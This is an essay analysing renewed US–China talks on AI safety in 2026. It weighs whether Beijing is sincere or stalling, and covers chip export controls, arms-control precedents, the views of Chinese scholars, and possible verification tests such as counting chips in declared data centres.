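McGuire argued before the Beijing summit that China would not negotiate in good faith. He thinks China worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with AI, and that it believes it can close the gap. He therefore expects it to refuse any limit that would stop it from catching up. If it did sign one, he expects it would cheat, because he thinks nobody could verify compliance.

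McGuire also cites China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire adds that Chinese leaders have never lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months of that crisis.

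He proposes limiting the talks to safety, refusing to discuss chip controls there, and tightening those controls at the same time. He expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. If Washington stopped Chinese companies from buying, renting and smuggling American chips, and from using American tools to make their own, he thinks the American lead could grow to 18 or 24 months. China would then have reason to accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States.

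The Soviet record partly supports this, since Moscow refused a missile freeze while it expected to gain ground and opened talks once it risked falling behind again. By 1969, though, the Soviet Union also had enough missiles to bargain almost as an equal. McGuire accepts that a China two years behind would have little leverage, but he does not explain why an American government with such a lead would agree to limit its own companies. If Beijing doubts that Washington would agree, tighter controls may only persuade it to build its own chips faster.

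Bessent's account of Shenzhen is also in tension with McGuire's argument. McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which the two countries would give up the advantages of AI. A real agreement covering all major military action would disprove that prediction, but an unwritten one that leaves "major" undefined does not.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, wants the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing binding. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* draws warnings from two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships for about a decade. Japan then withdrew and built freely, after the other navies had spent years designing their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons programme. The institute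 expects both problems with AI, because it sees no equivalent of a ship's tonnage to measure and no way to tell permitted research from forbidden research. It would settle for crisis channels, voluntary norms and regular contact.

These examples do not rule out every agreement. Japan left the naval treaty openly, so the other powers had some time to respond, and the biological weapons ban had no inspectors. Research is hard to observe, but inspectors could count chips in declared data centres, as Scher and Thiergart have proposed. A leading state that followed the institute's advice would never offer a limit, so it would never find out whether the trailing state would accept one.

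Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks 2026 is a much better time to talk than 2024. Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, has developed its own tests for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said their results were similar to his company's. Singer recommends that talks start with how each country tests its models. The two sides could compare ways of organising "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the fault. They should not share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts they use to extract sensitive information. Like McGuire, he rejects any deal that would ease chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety.

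Some former officials value the talks for what Washington would learn. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that dialogue shows where China is going with AI and what has failed there. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she added that Americans who refused to talk would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Such learning is a side effect in Iklé's sense, and it gives even a Chinese government that negotiates sincerely a reason to reveal little. Senator Richard Blumenthal expressed a similar fear on the American side, telling Semafor that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

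### The Chinese suspicion of containment

Chinese scholars who support the talks also worry that Washington will use safety to hold China back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports, testing methods and techniques for detecting fake images. But she says China would not accept a passive role in a review system that the United States designed alone. She also does not want AI security to become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

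Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, says Washington contradicts itself by wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat and adding restrictions. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

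The suspicion has some basis. McGuire openly recommends using the period of talks to widen the gap, and Bessent says the United States must stay ahead. But a government unwilling to accept limits on any terms could also use the suspicion as a convenient excuse. Xiao herself criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which has left the United States to propose many of the topics.

Researchers at Fudan University call chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity. This test is too strict for the United States, because chip controls are its main leverage, and a leading state negotiating in good faith might keep them until the trailing state had accepted limits and inspectors.

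Other Chinese scholars have made fairly specific proposals. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, proposes turning the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons into detailed rules and bringing in Britain, France and Russia. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines. These scholars do not speak for the government, but their proposals give Beijing more options than a general call for cooperation.

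### Whether Beijing is holding off chip controls

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the American commerce department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting American chips abroad. A data centre anywhere in the world will need a licence for covered chips if it gives a company with its headquarters or parent in China more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies will also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions for American firms.

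*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) gave 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, as the expected effective date of the US rule on remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) names the Treasury Department and the National Security Council as the rule's drafters. Treasury Secretary Bessent was therefore preparing AI talks with China while his department helped write new restrictions on the country.

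Xi nevertheless received Trump with unusual warmth, meeting him at the airport and embracing him. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that "Trump is Xi's best option". She thinks Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on divisions within Trump's administration and so have a reason to stay close to him. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, expects Democrats to push for stricter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. Both comments appear in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

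These readings are plausible, but they explain Xi's friendliness towards Trump better than his interest in AI safety. China also has a stronger way to discourage new controls than AI talks, because American manufacturers depend on its critical minerals. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January, and either could lose a lot if it collapsed. The AI dialogue is probably a minor part of what restrains Washington.

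Xi's calls for safety coordination are also weak evidence that he is sincere, because a government that was stalling could make them without conceding anything. In July he devoted one of the four main parts of a speech in Shanghai to AI safety, and he raised human control again in Washington and Shenzhen.

During the Beijing summit, Reuters reported that the US commerce department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The total, up to about 750,000, is a thousand times the limit in November's rule. Nvidia had delivered none by late May, and in November Bessent still saw a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If Beijing were talking mainly to obtain American chips, it would probably have let its companies order more of them.

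But the terms were also unattractive. The American government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. China also wants to develop its own industry, and Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41 per cent of AI chip shipments in the country in 2025. It could still be stalling to protect its supply of foreign chipmaking equipment. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict that supply further by bringing allied countries' controls into line with American ones.

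**The programme during the talks.** China's AI companies have kept advancing, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 between the agreement to talk and the first session. The release is weak evidence of China's intentions, because China had not promised to stop anything and a government would have allowed it whether it was stalling, hedging or sincere. In Iran's case, observers could at least compare the work at Isfahan with the suspensions Iran had accepted.

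The talks did not prevent the November rule, but there is one sign that better relations had delayed an earlier restriction on sales to Megaspeed. The Singapore-based company rents computing power to Chinese firms and is under investigation over suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Bessent complained that the commerce department had been late to restrict sales to it. Trump then suggested that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

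If Trump was right, Chinese companies gained some months of access to advanced chips. But he was guessing at a colleague's motives, and the commerce and justice departments say the investigation began in 2024. Any restraint may also have been due more to the trade truce than to an AI dialogue that began in September.

The gain would have been modest in any case. Suppose, for illustration, that friendlier relations delayed a control by six months, and that the control would have slowed Chinese progress by a tenth. China would then have gained about 0.6 months, which is small compared with a lag of eight months. It would gain far more by stopping a much broader set of controls, like those McGuire wants.

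### Whether Washington is the less willing side

In public, Xi has called for joint action on AI safety more consistently than Trump. The Trump administration let the Geneva dialogue lapse, and in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

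Trump softened his earlier statements after the summit. He announced joint guardrails at the White House and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", as long as they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The earlier and later statements are compatible if he rejects worldwide rules but would accept a few understandings with Xi. They leave little room for a limit on the most advanced models, because AI companies expect to make their money from those models.

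The United States would also have reason to delay if it expected AI-driven research to widen its lead. Bessent has said the United States can discuss AI with China because it is ahead. Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes this will not readily accept a limit on his own country's AI programme, and may prefer talks that produce incident alerts and calmer trade relations.

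China's greater interest in talks does not mean it is more willing to accept limits. McGuire says Beijing has long sought an AI dialogue because it hopes to gain access to technology. Xi has not publicly offered to cap China's compute or open its data centres, and Washington has not publicly rejected such an offer. Trump may be more reluctant than Xi to regulate AI but no more reluctant to sign a particular agreement.

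Beijing also has to consider whether Washington could keep a bargain. Bessent and Lutnick have disagreed about chips, and several bills in Congress would tighten export controls whatever Trump promised. Even a Chinese government that wanted an agreement might therefore keep building its own chips in case the next Congress or president abandoned the deal. Iran hedged for a similar reason after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, though China has much less to fear from a broken promise.

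### What would separate stalling from sincerity

China went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after the new chip rule. This is only weak evidence of commitment, because a stalling government would also have gone while Washington could still impose further controls. If nine in ten sincere governments and eight in ten stalling ones would have attended, an observer who initially put the chance of sincerity at 50 per cent would raise it only to about 53 per cent.

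A walkout would have been almost as hard to interpret, because even supporters of the talks regard new restrictions as a provocation. Xiao, for example, asked for no new restrictions before a dialogue.

China could improve modestly on the Geneva talks by sending engineers instead of diplomats. R Street similarly complains that, on the American side, the Treasury Department has no particular expertise in AI safety. But a government that wanted to stall could also send a few engineers, so their presence wouldn't show that it was negotiating in good faith.

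The incident channel offers a better test. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent, a prompt and accurate alert would embarrass the company and reveal something about what its systems could do. A government that joined the channel only to create goodwill would be tempted to say nothing. Its silence would prove little unless outsiders learned of the incident some other way, as the IAEA learned of Iran's advanced centrifuge designs from Libya.

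A proposal to count the chips in declared data centres, and then limit their use, would give the most useful evidence of whether China was sincere or stalling. Suppose six in ten sincere governments would admit the inspectors, but only one in ten stalling governments would, and that the sincere governments that refused were afraid of exposing military sites. If China were initially thought equally likely to be sincere or stalling, acceptance would raise the probability that it was sincere from 50 per cent to about 86 per cent, and refusal would lower it to about 31 per cent. If China refused, the United States could offer a less intrusive method, such as neutral inspectors who report only the total, and see whether its objection changed.

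No such test has taken place, because neither government has publicly proposed a limit. There is no evidence yet of what terms China would accept, what it would ask for in return, or whether it would stop asking for more once it received a fair offer. McGuire and Singer would both keep chip controls out of any bargain. That would protect American leverage, but it would also keep Washington from learning whether Beijing would trade real restraint for a limited, reversible easing of the controls.

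The United States would face the same test, because a count of Chinese chips would probably require a count of American ones. The United States balked at opening its own sites during the missile talks of the 1980s. In Miami, it could start with something easier and ask China to publish Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding under China's own name.
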